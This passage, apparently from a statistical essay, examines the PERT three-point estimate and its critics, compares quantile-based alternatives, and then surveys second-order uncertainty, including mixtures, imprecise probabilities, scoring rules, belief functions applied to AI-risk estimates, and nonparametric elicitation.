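In the original units, the straight line becomes (a + 4m + b)/6. The 4 therefore comes from the slope, 4/6, of a line that roughly fits five calculated points. The fit is good except when the likely time is at or very near one end of the range.

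The report described the choice of the beta distribution as "dictated by intuition because empirical evidence is lacking". The formula places the estimate one third of the way from the most likely time to the middle of the range, and the report acknowledged that a quarter, a half or a tenth might be better. The team planned to make this fraction adjustable in their computer program and to reconsider it once they could compare estimates with actual times.

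Readers of the 1959 article kept asking where the distribution came from, so Clark, one of its four co-authors, explained in a letter, *The PERT Model for the Distribution of an Activity Time* (1962). He conceded that the article's analytic details had confused many analysts. Ortiz and Schwarz summarise his answer as convenience, because the beta's parameters follow from the two extremes and the mode by simple algebra. Other curves would also have worked. In *Another Look at the PERT Assumptions* (1973), Kotiah and Wallace looked for the distribution that adds as little information as possible to what the analyst already has, and arrived at a normal curve with its ends cut off.

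### A worked example

Suppose an engineer says that a turbine repair will take at least 2 weeks, most likely 4 and at most 12. The PERT formula gives a mean of (2 + 16 + 12)/6 = 5 weeks and a standard deviation of (12 − 2)/6, or 1.67 weeks. The cubic equation gives a mean of 4.93 weeks, so the linear approximation is off by only 0.07 weeks here.

A beta distribution with the mean and standard deviation from these two formulas does not generally peak at the engineer's most likely value. Grubbs (1962), in *Attempts to Validate Certain PERT Statistics or 'Picking on PERT'*, showed that both formulas hold only under restrictive conditions. According to Hahn and López Martín (2015), in *Robust project management with the tilted beta distribution*, both hold exactly for only three shapes: one symmetrical curve and two lopsided ones that mirror each other. For the turbine, a beta distribution with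 a mean of 5 weeks and a standard deviation of 1.67 weeks peaks at 4.12 weeks, not the 4 weeks the engineer gave.

Modern software usually keeps the mean and the peak and lets the standard deviation change slightly. The result is the PERT distribution. In the usual notation, in which each parameter is one more than the p or q above, its parameters are

$$\alpha=1+4\,\frac{m-a}{b-a},\qquad \beta=1+4\,\frac{b-m}{b-a}$$

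and its variance, the square of the standard deviation, is

$$\frac{(\text{mean}-a)(b-\text{mean})}{7}$$

For the turbine, α is 1.8 and β is 4.2. The variance is 3 × 7/7 = 3, so the standard deviation is 1.73 weeks instead of 1.67.

The two parameters of PERT's beta distribution always add up to 6. For a given mean, a larger sum makes a beta distribution more concentrated. When both parameters are 1, they add up to 2 and the distribution is flat, with every value in the range equally likely. PERT always adds 4 to that sum, however much or little the expert knows.

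Analysts who dislike the beta distribution often use a triangular distribution instead. Its density rises linearly from the lowest value to the most likely one, then falls linearly to the highest. Its mean is the plain average of the three numbers, here 6 weeks. The next table compares it with the PERT distribution and a flat distribution over the same range.

| Distribution from 2 to 12 weeks | Mean | Standard deviation | Central 80% interval | Chance of more than 10 weeks |
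|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERT, peak at 4 | 5.0 | 1.73 | 2.9 to 7.5 | 0.4% |
| Triangular, peak at 4 | 6.0 | 2.16 | 3.4 to 9.2 | 5% |
| Flat | 7.0 | 2.89 | 3.0 to 11.0 | 20% |

The PERT distribution also fits poorly with the question the Navy team asked. An engineer who followed their definition would say 12 weeks because about one repair in a hundred takes longer than that. But the PERT distribution treats 12 weeks as impossible to exceed, and it gives a one-in-a-hundred chance that the repair will take longer than only about 9.5 weeks.

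### The argument against it

Hahn (2008), in *Mixture densities for project management activity times*, objected that an expert using PERT cannot change the variance without changing the range. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Two experts can give the same lowest, most likely and highest values and still differ greatly in how sure they are of the most likely one.
2. PERT calculates a distribution from those three values and nothing else.
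3. Therefore PERT gives both experts the same distribution, with the same spread.

Suppose two engineers both answer 2, 4 and 12 weeks. The first has supervised dozens of these repairs, and nearly all of them took about 4 weeks, apart from a few bad ones. The second has never seen one, and thinks 4 weeks is only slightly more likely than any other time between 2 and 12 weeks. PERT gives both engineers a standard deviation of 1.73 weeks, which may be too wide for the first and is much too narrow for the second, whose beliefs are close to the flat distribution. The second engineer believes there is almost a 20% chance that the repair will take more than 10 weeks, but under the PERT distribution the chance is 0.4%.

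PERT can also get the mean wrong. If an engineer considers all delays from 2 to 12 weeks almost equally likely, the mean is close to 7 weeks, but PERT gives 5. Critics usually focus on the variance, but an expert's uncertainty also affects the mean whenever the most likely value is off-centre. When an uncertain engineer's best guess is near the low end, PERT understates both the expected delay and the risk of a much longer delay.

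PERT's exact variance depends on the most likely value as well as the range. Hahn's objection is sometimes put as a complaint that the variance is constant for a given range, but that is true only of the shorthand for the standard deviation, (b − a)/6, which ignores the most likely value. Moving the peak from one end of the range to the middle raises the exact standard deviation from 0.14 of the range to 0.19. A flat distribution has 0.29, so no position of the peak comes close. An expert who moved the peak to look less certain would also have to misreport their best guess.

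Herrerías-Velasco, Herrerías-Pleguezuelo and van Dorp (2011), in *Revisiting the PERT mean and variance*, answered Hahn with a different variance formula. They kept the PERT mean and required the peak to be at the expert's most likely value. For any lopsided estimate, those two requirements force the parameters to add up to 6, which gives the exact variance above. The new formula repairs an inconsistency in the 1959 method but still gives the two engineers the same answer.

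Triangular distributions have the same problem, because their standard deviation is always between 0.20 and 0.24 of the range. That suits the second engineer better and the first one worse, and neither engineer can say which they need.

The three numbers fit every distribution that stays between 2 and 12 weeks and has a single peak at 4. The mean of such a distribution can be anywhere from 3 to 8 weeks, and its standard deviation anywhere from almost zero to about 3.1. PERT gives only one mean and one standard deviation from those ranges. Khan, Bickel and Hammond (2023), in *Determining the Accuracy of the Triangular and PERT Distributions*, compared the two distributions with others that have the same limits and peak, and concluded that both cause significant errors.

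The second premise is true by definition and the conclusion follows, so anyone defending PERT has to dispute the first premise or argue that this limitation does little harm.

### Can the expert widen the range?

A defender of PERT might say that the second engineer's range was too narrow, because someone who has never seen the repair has no good reason to rule out 13 weeks, or 20. If uncertain experts gave wider ranges, PERT would give them larger standard deviations, which would distinguish the second engineer from the first.

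Widening the range is often good advice, because in Alpert and Raiffa's experiments the true value often fell outside even the supposed minimum and maximum. But it does not help an expert whose range is already right and who has no idea where in it the value will fall.

Such experts are common because many quantities have natural limits. Suppose an expert is estimating what share of a country's firms will adopt a new accounting standard. They lean slightly towards 30% but would not be surprised by anything from 0% to 100%. PERT gives them a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, compared with 29 for a flat distribution, and only about a 1% chance that the share exceeds 80%. They cannot widen the range, because a share cannot be below 0% or above 100%.

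Where there is no natural limit, the expert can widen the range but must then give a number they do not believe. Suppose the second engineer has reason to think 12 weeks is the maximum, such as a contract under which the manufacturer replaces the turbine by then. To get a standard deviation of 2.9 weeks from PERT while keeping 2 and 4, the engineer would have to give a maximum of about 20 weeks. The mean would then be 6.3 weeks, still short of 7, and the distribution would put a chance of about 5% on repairs of more than 12 weeks, which the engineer thinks impossible. Later readers of the estimate would also think a 20-week repair was possible. The maximum would now depend on both the worst case and the engineer's confidence, and a reader could not separate the two.

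### Asking for quantiles instead of extremes

A better reply is to change the question. If the analyst asks for the 5% quantile, the median (the 50% quantile) and the 95% quantile, the two engineers will give different numbers even though they agree about the limits and the most likely value. Pearson and Tukey (1965) found weights that turn these three quantiles into an accurate mean:

$$\text{mean}\approx 0.185\,x_{0.05}+0.63\,x_{0.50}+0.185\,x_{0.95}$$

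Keefer and Bodily (1983), in *Three-Point Approximations for Continuous Random Variables*, proposed treating the same weights as probabilities. The analyst pretends that the quantity can take only three values, with probabilities of 18.5%, 63% and 18.5%, and calculates the variance of that distribution.

If the first engineer's beliefs match the PERT distribution, the quantiles are about 2.6, 4.8 and 8.2 weeks, which give a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 1.74, almost exactly right. If the second engineer's beliefs are flat, the quantiles are 2.5, 7 and 11.5 weeks, which give a mean of 7.0 and a standard deviation of 2.74, compared with a true standard deviation of 2.89. The lower quantiles hardly differ, so the second engineer's ignorance shows in the median and the upper quantile.

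Keefer and Bodily tested many such formulas on 78 beta distributions of different shapes. For each distribution, they gave every formula the correct inputs and compared its mean and variance with the true ones. Some of the average errors, ignoring sign, were:

| Method | Inputs | Error in the mean | Error in the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERT | Both extremes and the mode | 41.7% | 549% |
| Triangular, drawn to the extremes | Both extremes and the mode | 95.5% | 1,040% |
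| Triangular, fitted to quantiles | 5% and 95% quantiles and the mode | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Pearson–Tukey | 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles | 0.02% | 0.46% |
| Swanson–Megill (weights 0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles | 0.05% | 2.7% |

The two triangular rows are the most informative because they use the same shape. When the triangle's sides run to the true extremes, the average error in the variance is over 1,000%. When the analyst fits the triangle so that 5% of its area lies beyond each outer quantile, the error falls below 4%. Most of the error therefore comes from using extremes, and relatively little from the crude shape. Perry and Greig (1975), in *Estimating the Mean and Variance of Subjective Distributions in PERT*, kept PERT's most likely value but cut its weight from 4 to 0.95 and combined it with the 5% and 95% quantiles. In Keefer and Bodily's test, their mean was wrong by only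 0.37% on average.

However, the figures for PERT overstate the error an ordinary user should expect. PERT's largest error in the mean, 451%, comes from a distribution concentrated near the bottom of its range. On a scale from 0 to 1, its mean is 0.03, and it has only a 1% chance of exceeding about 0.10. The test used 1 as the highest value because that is the theoretical limit, but an engineer using the Navy's definition would have said 0.10. With one-in-a-hundred values at both ends, PERT's errors for that distribution would be much smaller but still substantial, with the mean about 11% too low and the standard deviation about a quarter too small.

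Ortiz and Schwarz repeated the test on beta distributions, excluding the most lopsided shapes, and on a second family of curves that looks just as plausible for task times. They also tried different weights for the three numbers. PERT-like formulas were never very accurate on either family, with a relative error of around 20% even with the best weights. As a compromise, they suggest giving the most likely value a weight of 8/10 and each extreme 1/10. That would lower the turbine's mean from 5 weeks to 4.6, which is the wrong direction for the second engineer.

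Keefer and Verdini (1993), in *Better Estimation of PERT Activity Time Parameters*, applied the quantile approach to project schedules. They report that their formulas are several orders of magnitude more accurate than PERT's for beta distributions, provided the inputs are accurate. They also argue that people can assess these inputs more reliably than extremes. Khan and colleagues reached a compatible result thirty years later, finding that distributions defined by the median tend to fit better than those defined by the mode. The median also has a practical advantage, because an interviewer can check it by asking whether the expert would be equally willing to bet on a value above it or below it.

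The formulas become less reliable when a few very large values are possible. Keefer and Bodily tested them on lognormal distributions, which have a long upper tail. The Pearson–Tukey variance is 6% too low when the 95% quantile is about 2.3 times the median, 37% too low at about 5 times, and 77% too low at about 12 times. The errors in the mean are smaller, at 0.1%, 1.5% and 8%. Some researchers think project times are lognormal, so this matters for schedules as well as for quantities that can vary by a factor of ten. Three values with three probabilities are also a poor guide to the chance of passing a particular threshold. To estimate that chance, an analyst should ask for more quantiles and draw a smooth curve through them.

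The most serious limitation is that the inputs must be accurate. Giving quantiles lets the second engineer express ignorance, but it does not help an overconfident engineer notice it. Keefer and Bodily deliberately excluded human error from their test, and they acknowledge that people find the 5% and 95% quantiles harder to judge than points nearer the middle. If an expert's 90% intervals contain the truth only half the time, the standard deviation calculated from them will be less than half what it should be, and it hardly matters whether the formula itself is accurate to half a percent.

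The choice of question still matters a great deal, because the same numbers imply different standard deviations as extremes and as quantiles. If 2 and 12 weeks are absolute limits, the PERT shorthand gives a standard deviation of 1.67 weeks. If they are the 5% and 95% quantiles, a rule that Pearson and Tukey also proposed divides the range by 3.25 instead of 6, which gives 3.1 weeks. An analyst who does not know which question the expert answered could get the standard deviation wrong by nearly a factor of two, even if the expert is well calibrated.

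### Do the errors matter for a whole project?

PERT's users could accept all of this and reply that they care about the length of the whole project, where errors in single tasks may cancel out. Roos and den Hertog (2021), in *A distributionally robust analysis of the program evaluation and review technique*, provide the best evidence for this view. They asked how wrong PERT could be under any alternative to the beta distribution, rather than comparing it with just one.

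They assumed that the analyst knows each task's lowest, highest and mean duration, and that the durations are independent. They then found which distributions fitting these assumptions would make the project's expected length as long as possible. In this worst case, each task takes its lowest, mean or highest duration, with suitable probabilities. They could therefore calculate the expected length by going through the combinations, but a project with many tasks has so many combinations that they needed a special algorithm and some approximations.

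They applied this to standard test projects with 30 to 120 tasks, each of which could take between 95% and 115% of its mean duration. The worst case averaged less than 1% longer than the PERT estimate and was never more than 3% longer. When they let tasks take between 85% and 145% of the mean, the gap grew roughly in proportion to the range. They concluded that PERT's assumptions about the beta distribution and its variance do limited harm.

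Roos and den Hertog's result is sound for the question they asked, but it does not answer Hahn's objection, partly because the calculation takes each task's mean as known. In the two engineers' case, the mean is part of what is in dispute, since PERT gives a mean of 5 weeks for an engineer whose own mean is nearly 7. The analysis behind the 3% figure also fixed each task's average deviation from its mean at the value that PERT's beta distribution implies. Without that assumption, the gaps they reported were larger but still averaged no more than 2% in any group of the 30-task projects with the narrow range.

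The ranges were also narrow. A range from 95% to 115% has a width of 20% of the mean, while the turbine's range, from 2 to 12 weeks with a mean of 5, has a width of 200%. Roos and den Hertog include a small example with ranges that wide, in which five tasks each take between 0 and 2 units of time, with a mean of 1. If the analyst knows only the variance of each task, the project's expected length could be anywhere from 3.07 to 3.68 units, a difference of about 20%. They call deviations of this size unrealistically large and use the example only as an illustration. Such deviations may be unrealistic for routine construction work, but experts on unfamiliar subjects often give even wider ranges.

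Finally, the spread of individual tasks has little effect on the expected length of a project. If ten tasks follow one another, the expected total is the sum of the ten means, whatever the spreads are. Spread affects the expected length only when tasks run in parallel, because the project has to wait for the slowest. The Navy team knew this and gave the example of two parallel tasks, each expected to take 12 months with a standard deviation of 1 month. Both will be finished after about 12.5 months on average, but the PERT calculation gives 12. If the standard deviation were 1.7 months, the average would be nearly 13. The Navy team guessed that the bias for the whole programme might be a couple of months. Roos and den Hertog confirm that the PERT figure is the most optimistic one compatible with the known means and ranges.

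Planners usually also want to know the chance of missing a deadline, which depends heavily on spread. Suppose ten independent tasks follow one another, each taking at least 2 weeks, most likely 7 and at most 12. The expected total is 70 weeks whether the experts' beliefs follow the PERT distribution or are almost flat, so a test of expected length would find no difference. But the chance of taking more than 80 weeks is about 5% with the PERT distribution and 14% with the almost flat one. If the tasks are not independent, for instance because the same shortage of parts would delay them all, the chance of a long overrun is higher with either distribution.

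*PERT Completion Times Revisited* simulated simple example projects from two textbooks and found errors large enough to raise serious questions about PERT's estimates of whole-project duration. The errors come partly from the distribution shape assumed for each task's duration and partly from paths that unexpectedly turn out to be the longest. Neither kind of error reliably cancels out as a project grows, since a larger network has more paths that could become the longest.

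Even so, the shape of the distribution may matter less to a project schedule than the accuracy of the experts' three numbers. MacCrimmon and Ryavec (1964), in *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions*, distinguished errors caused by the beta distribution, by the formulas for the mean and standard deviation, and by the experts' three numbers. Hajdu and Bokor (2014), whose work Ortiz and Schwarz review, found that switching between distributions changed a project's completion time less than a 10% error in the three numbers did. Experts' errors also tend toward underestimation. Hahn and López Martín cite a study by Hill and colleagues (2000) in which expert project managers sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated how long work would take, but erred by more when they underestimated.

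## What uncertainty about uncertainty means

An engineer who has never seen a turbine repair does not know how long one takes, and may also doubt any particular way of spreading the probability between 2 and 12 weeks. This second doubt is second-order uncertainty, or uncertainty about which probability distribution is right for a quantity. It differs from the confidence rating in a four-step elicitation, which only sets the stated confidence level of an interval.

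### Two coins

Suppose an expert knows that one coin is fair and knows nothing about another, which might land heads anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time. A common way to model the second coin is to treat every bias as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The chance of heads on the next toss is then the average of all the possible biases, or 1/2, the same as for the fair coin. A ticket that pays $1 on heads is therefore worth 50 cents with either coin.

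The coins differ once there are two tosses. The fair coin lands heads twice with probability 1/4. A coin with bias p does so with probability p², and averaging over the possible biases gives

$$\int_0^1 p^2\,dp=\frac{1}{3}$$

If a coin's average bias is 1/2, the chance that two tosses both land heads is 1/4 plus the variance of the bias. A uniform prior has a variance of 1/12, so the chance is 1/3. If the coin is equally likely to have heads on both sides or tails on both sides, the variance is 1/4 and the chance is 1/2. The variance doesn't affect the chance of heads on a single toss, which depends only on the average bias.

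The gap widens with more tosses. Ten heads in a row have a probability of about 1 in 1,000 with the fair coin and 1 in 11 with the unknown one. In 100 tosses, a 95% interval for the number of heads runs from about 40 to 60 with the fair coin and from about 2 to 98 with the unknown one. Similarly, an expert whose best guess is that 50 of 100 new components will fail could have either interval in mind. *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data*, a guide from Dstl, Britain's defence research laboratory, therefore recommends asking for a best guess and some indication of the expert's confidence in it.

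The expert also learns more from tossing some coins than others. For the fair coin, the expert's probability of heads stays at 1/2 whatever happens. For the unknown coin, it rises to 2/3 after one head. If the expert has already seen the unknown coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses, one more head raises the probability only from 50% to 50.5%.

Second-order uncertainty matters when several outcomes depend on the same unknown, or when the expert will learn from some outcomes before forecasting others. It does not affect the value of a single yes-or-no bet.

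### A quantity with an uncertain spread

Suppose a quantity follows a normal distribution centred on zero, but the expert thinks its standard deviation could be either 1 or 3, with equal odds. The distribution for the next value is the average of the two curves:

$$f(x)=\tfrac12\,N(x;\,0,1^2)+\tfrac12\,N(x;\,0,3^2)$$

Here N(x; 0, s²) is the height at x of a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation s. A weighted average of distributions, like this one, is called a mixture distribution. The variance here is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, so an analyst might replace the mixture with a single normal curve of the same variance, which has a standard deviation of about 2.24.

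To find the mixture's 50% interval, the analyst looks for limits that contain half the probability, averaged across the two curves. Limits of ±1.08 contain 72% of the narrow curve's probability and 28% of the wide curve's, which average to 50%. The same method gives the other intervals.

| Central interval | Mixture | Single normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±1.08 | ±1.51 |
| 80% | ±2.58 | ±2.87 |
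| 90% | ±3.85 | ±3.68 |
| 95% | ±4.93 | ±4.38 |
| 99% | ±6.98 | ±5.76 |

The single curve is too wide in the middle and too narrow at the ends. It gives a 0.7% chance of a value more than 6 units from zero, while the mixture gives 2.3%. Uncertainty about the spread can therefore change a forecast of even a single continuous quantity, because it changes the distribution's shape as well as its width.

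Once the expert has averaged the two curves, however, the mixture is an ordinary distribution. One outcome cannot show whether the expert was unsure which of two curves was right or held one curve of that shape. As with the coins, the difference appears when there are several outcomes. The chance that two values are both more than 3 from zero is 5.0% if they share the same unknown standard deviation, but 2.6% if each has its own independent one. An early observation can also remove much of the doubt about a shared standard deviation. A first value of 4, for example, makes a standard deviation of 3 about 400 times as likely as one of 1.

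The equal odds in the example play the same role as the certainty weight in the mixtures proposed to replace PERT. Kantor (2019), in *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation*, suggested letting experts set the spread by eye instead. Experts give a low value, a median and a high value, then see several curves that fit those numbers. An expert who named a distant limit "just to cover all the bases" picks a curve that falls away quickly. One who thinks the truth could as easily be at the limit as at the median picks a flatter curve and adjusts it with a slider. Kantor had not tried this on real experts, and acknowledged that they might accept a curve just to get to the next step.

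Kantor applied this idea to the risk of attacks, which analysts often calculate as threat × vulnerability × consequences. The first two factors are probabilities, so a distribution for either one expresses uncertainty about a probability, like the distribution for the unknown coin's bias. If the three factors are independent and the analyst wants only the average loss from one possible attack, the analyst needs only their means. If one unknown weakness affects fifty sites, the analyst also needs the spread of the distribution for vulnerability to find the chance that many sites fail together.

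### The case for a single distribution

An expert who can put odds on several distributions can average them into one, as above. If the expert doubts the odds, averaging over that doubt again produces a single distribution. O'Hagan and Oakley (2004), in *Probability is perfect, but we can't elicit it perfectly*, argue that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty. On this view, the two coins need no new theory, because the chance of two heads and how much each new toss should change the expert's probability of heads fully describe the difference between them. A single distribution is also practical, because hit rates and the interval score need definite quantiles.

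Ellsberg's 1961 problem is the best-known challenge to describing a person's uncertainty with a single probability distribution. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse, so no single distribution fits both. These people seem to be avoiding the bets with unknown odds.

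This shows how people choose, but they may not be right to choose that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes an alternative explanation from Al-Najjar and Weinstein. They suggest that people are applying a habit from real life, where someone who offers a bet on unknown odds may have rigged it. It also cites experiments in which the pattern was rarer than researchers usually assume.

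A problem with flat distributions is harder to answer. The encyclopedia credits Chandler with observing that if every value of a quantity is equally likely, the values of its reciprocal are not. Suppose the second engineer has no idea how long the repair will take within the range of 2 to 12 weeks. A flat distribution over weeks gives a 50% chance that it takes more than 7. But the engineer could equally have no idea how fast the crew works, between a twelfth and a half of the job per week, and a flat distribution over speeds gives a 14% chance that the repair takes more than 7 weeks. Both distributions describe the same repair, and a completely ignorant engineer has no reason to prefer one scale over the other.

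In an interview, the analyst can show the engineer both figures and ask which is closer. This often works because few experts are completely ignorant. But if the engineer has no answer, any single distribution will contain a number that came from the analyst's choice of scale.

### Answering with a set of distributions

Imprecise probability represents ignorance by a set of distributions instead of one. The set for the fair coin contains only 1/2, and the set for the unknown coin contains every probability from 0 to 1. Keynes had already argued in 1921 that some probabilities cannot be measured by a number, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* recounts.

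An imprecise answer gives a range for the probability itself, as in "a chance of between 50% and 70% that the repair takes over 7 weeks." It is easy to confuse with an ordinary uncertainty interval, such as "an 80% chance that the repair takes between 2 and 12 weeks," which is precise because it gives a single probability.

The main argument for sets of probabilities is that an answer should be no more definite than the evidence. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary. Someone with a precise probability must also find at least one side of any bet acceptable, while someone with a wide range can decline both. Sets also explain the Ellsberg choices. The chance of blue is anywhere from 0 to 2/3, so someone who judges each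 bet by its worst case prefers to bet on red, whose chance is exactly 1/3. They also prefer "blue or yellow", at exactly 2/3, to "red or yellow", which could be as low as 1/3.

Uncertainty about uncertainty becomes a problem when someone has to act on it. Suppose the expert with the uncertain spread will say only that the standard deviation is between 1 and 3. The 95% interval could then be as narrow as ±1.96 or as wide as ±5.88, but a planner who needs a safety margin must still pick a number. Elga (2010) shows the problem more clearly with two bets on the unknown coin. Bet A loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, while bet B wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a precise probability of heads will accept at least one, because A is favourable when that probability is below 60% and B when it is above 40%. But a person who judges each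 offer separately by its worst case will refuse both and miss the guaranteed $5.

Elga concluded that no decision rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid refusing both bets. Chandler, and Sahlin and Weirich, pointed out a rule that does, and Elga acknowledged it. Bradley and Steele replied that the rule leads to strange choices in other problems, and that refusing both bets may be permissible anyway. A set of probabilities therefore doesn't determine which bets to accept, and supporters of using sets disagree about what should determine it.

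Using a range of probabilities can also make it hard to learn from evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the expert's probability that it favors heads ranges from 0% to 100%. A head multiplies the odds by 9 for every probability in the range, but the range will still run from 0% to 100% however many heads follow. If the range had started at 10% to 90%, one head would move it to between 50% and 99%. The statistician Peter Walley accepted that evidence cannot narrow a completely open range and recommended starting with a nearly open one. But the expert then has to justify the exact ends of the range, which is the same kind of demand that made a single number seem arbitrary.

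An expert's range can widen when they learn something, so its width is not a reliable measure of ignorance. Suppose somebody writes a true statement on the heads side of a fair coin and its denial on the tails side, then hides which side is which. The expert has no idea which statement is true. Before the toss, the expert's probability of heads is exactly 1/2. After the coin lands, the expert can read the statement facing up, and the coin shows heads only if that statement is true. The expert's probability of heads therefore widens to the full range from 0 to 1.

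### Why imprecise answers are hard to score

Proper scoring rules such as the interval score do not extend easily to imprecise answers. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012) proved in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* that if experts forecast with a lower and an upper probability, no rule that gives a single number as the score can always make the honest forecast the only best one.

It is hard to score a range of probabilities in a way that rewards honesty. The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster honestly believes the chance of rain is 50–70%, and a scoring rule averages the Brier scores of the two ends. The forecaster scores 0.17 if it rains and 0.37 if it stays dry. A forecast of 60% would have scored 0.16 and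 0.36, so the rule discourages the honest range. The analyst could correct for this by subtracting 0.02 from the score of anyone who gives that range. The range would then score 0.15 and 0.35, and a forecaster who really believes 60% would do better by giving the range instead.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, conclude from a slightly more general theorem that nobody can hold both that accuracy is what makes beliefs rational and that rational beliefs may be imprecise. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, attribute this conflict to leaving out the person who will use the forecast. An imprecise forecaster cannot tell which report is best without knowing how the user will turn the range into a decision. But if the forecaster knows that the user will take the middle of the range, 50–70% and 60% lead to the same action, so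 the forecaster gains nothing by revealing the width. Singh and colleagues therefore have the user announce only the odds of using each of several decision methods, then pick one at random to calculate the score. With suitable odds, the honest range is the only best report. This requires a user who can list the possible methods in advance and will stick to the random choice.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, keep ordinary scores and ask which forecasts would be acceptable to a person who holds a set of probabilities instead of just one. If the person accepts any forecast that is best according to at least one member of the set, the accepted forecasts reproduce the set exactly. If the person judges forecasts by their worst case, the score elicits only one number. Under the Brier score, that number is 50% whenever the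 person's range includes 50%, so the expert who knows the coin is fair and the expert who knows nothing about it give the same answer. Under another proper score that the paper describes, the second expert would say 57.7%.

One compromise is to ask experts for a range and a best guess within it. Lyon (2017) developed a model of this kind and reported evidence that it can improve combined estimates. Analysts can score the best guess in the usual way. The range is useful even unscored, because they can check whether a decision would change anywhere within it.

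### Separate support for and against

A belief function measures how far the evidence supports a claim and, separately, how far it supports the claim's denial. Whatever remains counts as ignorance. Shafer set out the theory in 1976, building on work by Dempster. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) recommends the theory for estimating the risk that AI will cause a catastrophe.

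In Lohn's example, an observer has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so the belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Only the two blank sides are ruled out, so the plausibility of a star, meaning the share of sides that could still have one, is 4/6. An observer who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3. Lohn divides the evidence into three shares: 1/6 for, 2/6 against and 3/6 unknown.

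The argument for keeping the shares apart is that evidence for a claim can be weak even when there is no evidence against it. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses somebody, the accusation gives 80% support for guilt. The other 20% is the chance that the witness is unreliable. It does not support innocence, because an unreliable witness's accusation is not evidence either way.

Lohn applies this to a study in which a group worried about AI put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Both groups could have the same belief of 0.05% that catastrophe will occur. The sceptics might have strong evidence against it (49.95%) and the worried group almost none (0.15%), with ignorance making up the rest. The groups would then disagree about the strength of the evidence against catastrophe and about how much anyone knows. Lohn does not claim that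 they thought this, since nobody asked them. He proposes that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

Those two questions seem useful, but the arithmetic built on the answers is much less secure. Lohn converts the shares to a probability by dividing the support for a claim by the total support for and against:

$$p=\frac{C}{C+N}$$

Here C is the support for catastrophe and N is the support against it. The formula leaves out ignorance, so an expert with 0.1% support for catastrophe, none against it and 99.9% ignorance would get a probability of 100%. For an expert with no evidence, the formula would give zero divided by zero.

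When an analyst combines experts' beliefs, the result also depends on how the analyst treats ignorance and conflict. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts have 15% and 20% confidence in a catastrophe. If the analyst counts the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, the combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%, because each expert adds independent support. If the analyst counts them as evidence against a catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives 4.2%. It multiplies the shares on which the experts agree, discards the conflict between them and rescales what remains. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance instead, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

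Dempster's rule can also give startling results. In an example from Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure of meningitis and another is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives a 1% chance to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, so the rule makes it certain. Ordinary probability theory gives the same result if the analyst multiplies the doctors' probabilities, because each doctor gave the other's diagnosis a probability of zero. Lohn acknowledges that the variety of combination rules and their strange outcomes are an important shortcoming.

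A more basic difficulty for calibration is that belief and plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on a probability after an analyst combines conflicting evidence. It is then unclear what record of outcomes would show that an expert's beliefs were too high or too low. Lohn says the aim of using belief and plausibility is mainly to think and communicate more clearly about risk, rather than to be accurate. That is reasonable, but an analyst who wants to check experts against outcomes still has to rely on the probability.

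### The analyst's uncertainty about the expert

An expert may have a definite distribution in mind, but an analyst who has heard only a few numbers can still be unsure what it is. Suppose an expert gives a median of 0 and quartiles (the 25% and 75% quantiles) of −1.08 and 1.08. These answers fit both the mixture described earlier and a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.6. The 95% interval is ±4.93 with the mixture and ±3.14 with the normal curve, and a value more than 6 from zero is over a hundred times as likely with the mixture.

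Analysts usually choose a convenient family of curves and fit one member to the answers. Oakley and O'Hagan (2007), in *Uncertainty in prior elicitations*, identify two faults in this practice. It forces the expert's beliefs into the family, and it ignores all the other curves that would have fitted equally well. Their method is nonparametric, which means that it does not require the expert's curve to belong to any particular family. It treats the whole curve as the unknown and works roughly as follows:

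1. The analyst starts with a simple curve, such as a normal one, without fixing its centre or width, and assumes that the expert's real curve varies smoothly around it. A Gaussian process describes this variation. It is a probability distribution over whole curves, in which the heights at any set of points have a joint normal distribution and nearby heights tend to be similar.
2. Each of the expert's answers fixes an area under the curve. In the example, a quarter of the area lies below −1.08, a quarter lies between −1.08 and 0, and so on. The total area must be 1.
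3. Areas are sums of heights, so they also have normal distributions, and standard formulas show which curves remain likely after the expert's answers. The analyst also excludes curves that fall below zero, since a probability cannot be negative.
4. The result is an average curve with a band around it, which shows how much the expert's curve could differ from the average at each point.

An expert who says "25%" may not be able to distinguish it from 22% or 28%. The analyst can also allow for this imprecision by treating the stated areas as approximate, which widens the band.

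The starting curve still matters where the expert has said little, especially beyond the outermost quantile. If it is a normal distribution, the method will tend to favour thin tails there. Gosling, Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) published a version for distributions with heavy tails. Even a narrow band describes only what the expert believes, so the method cannot correct an expert who is overprecise.

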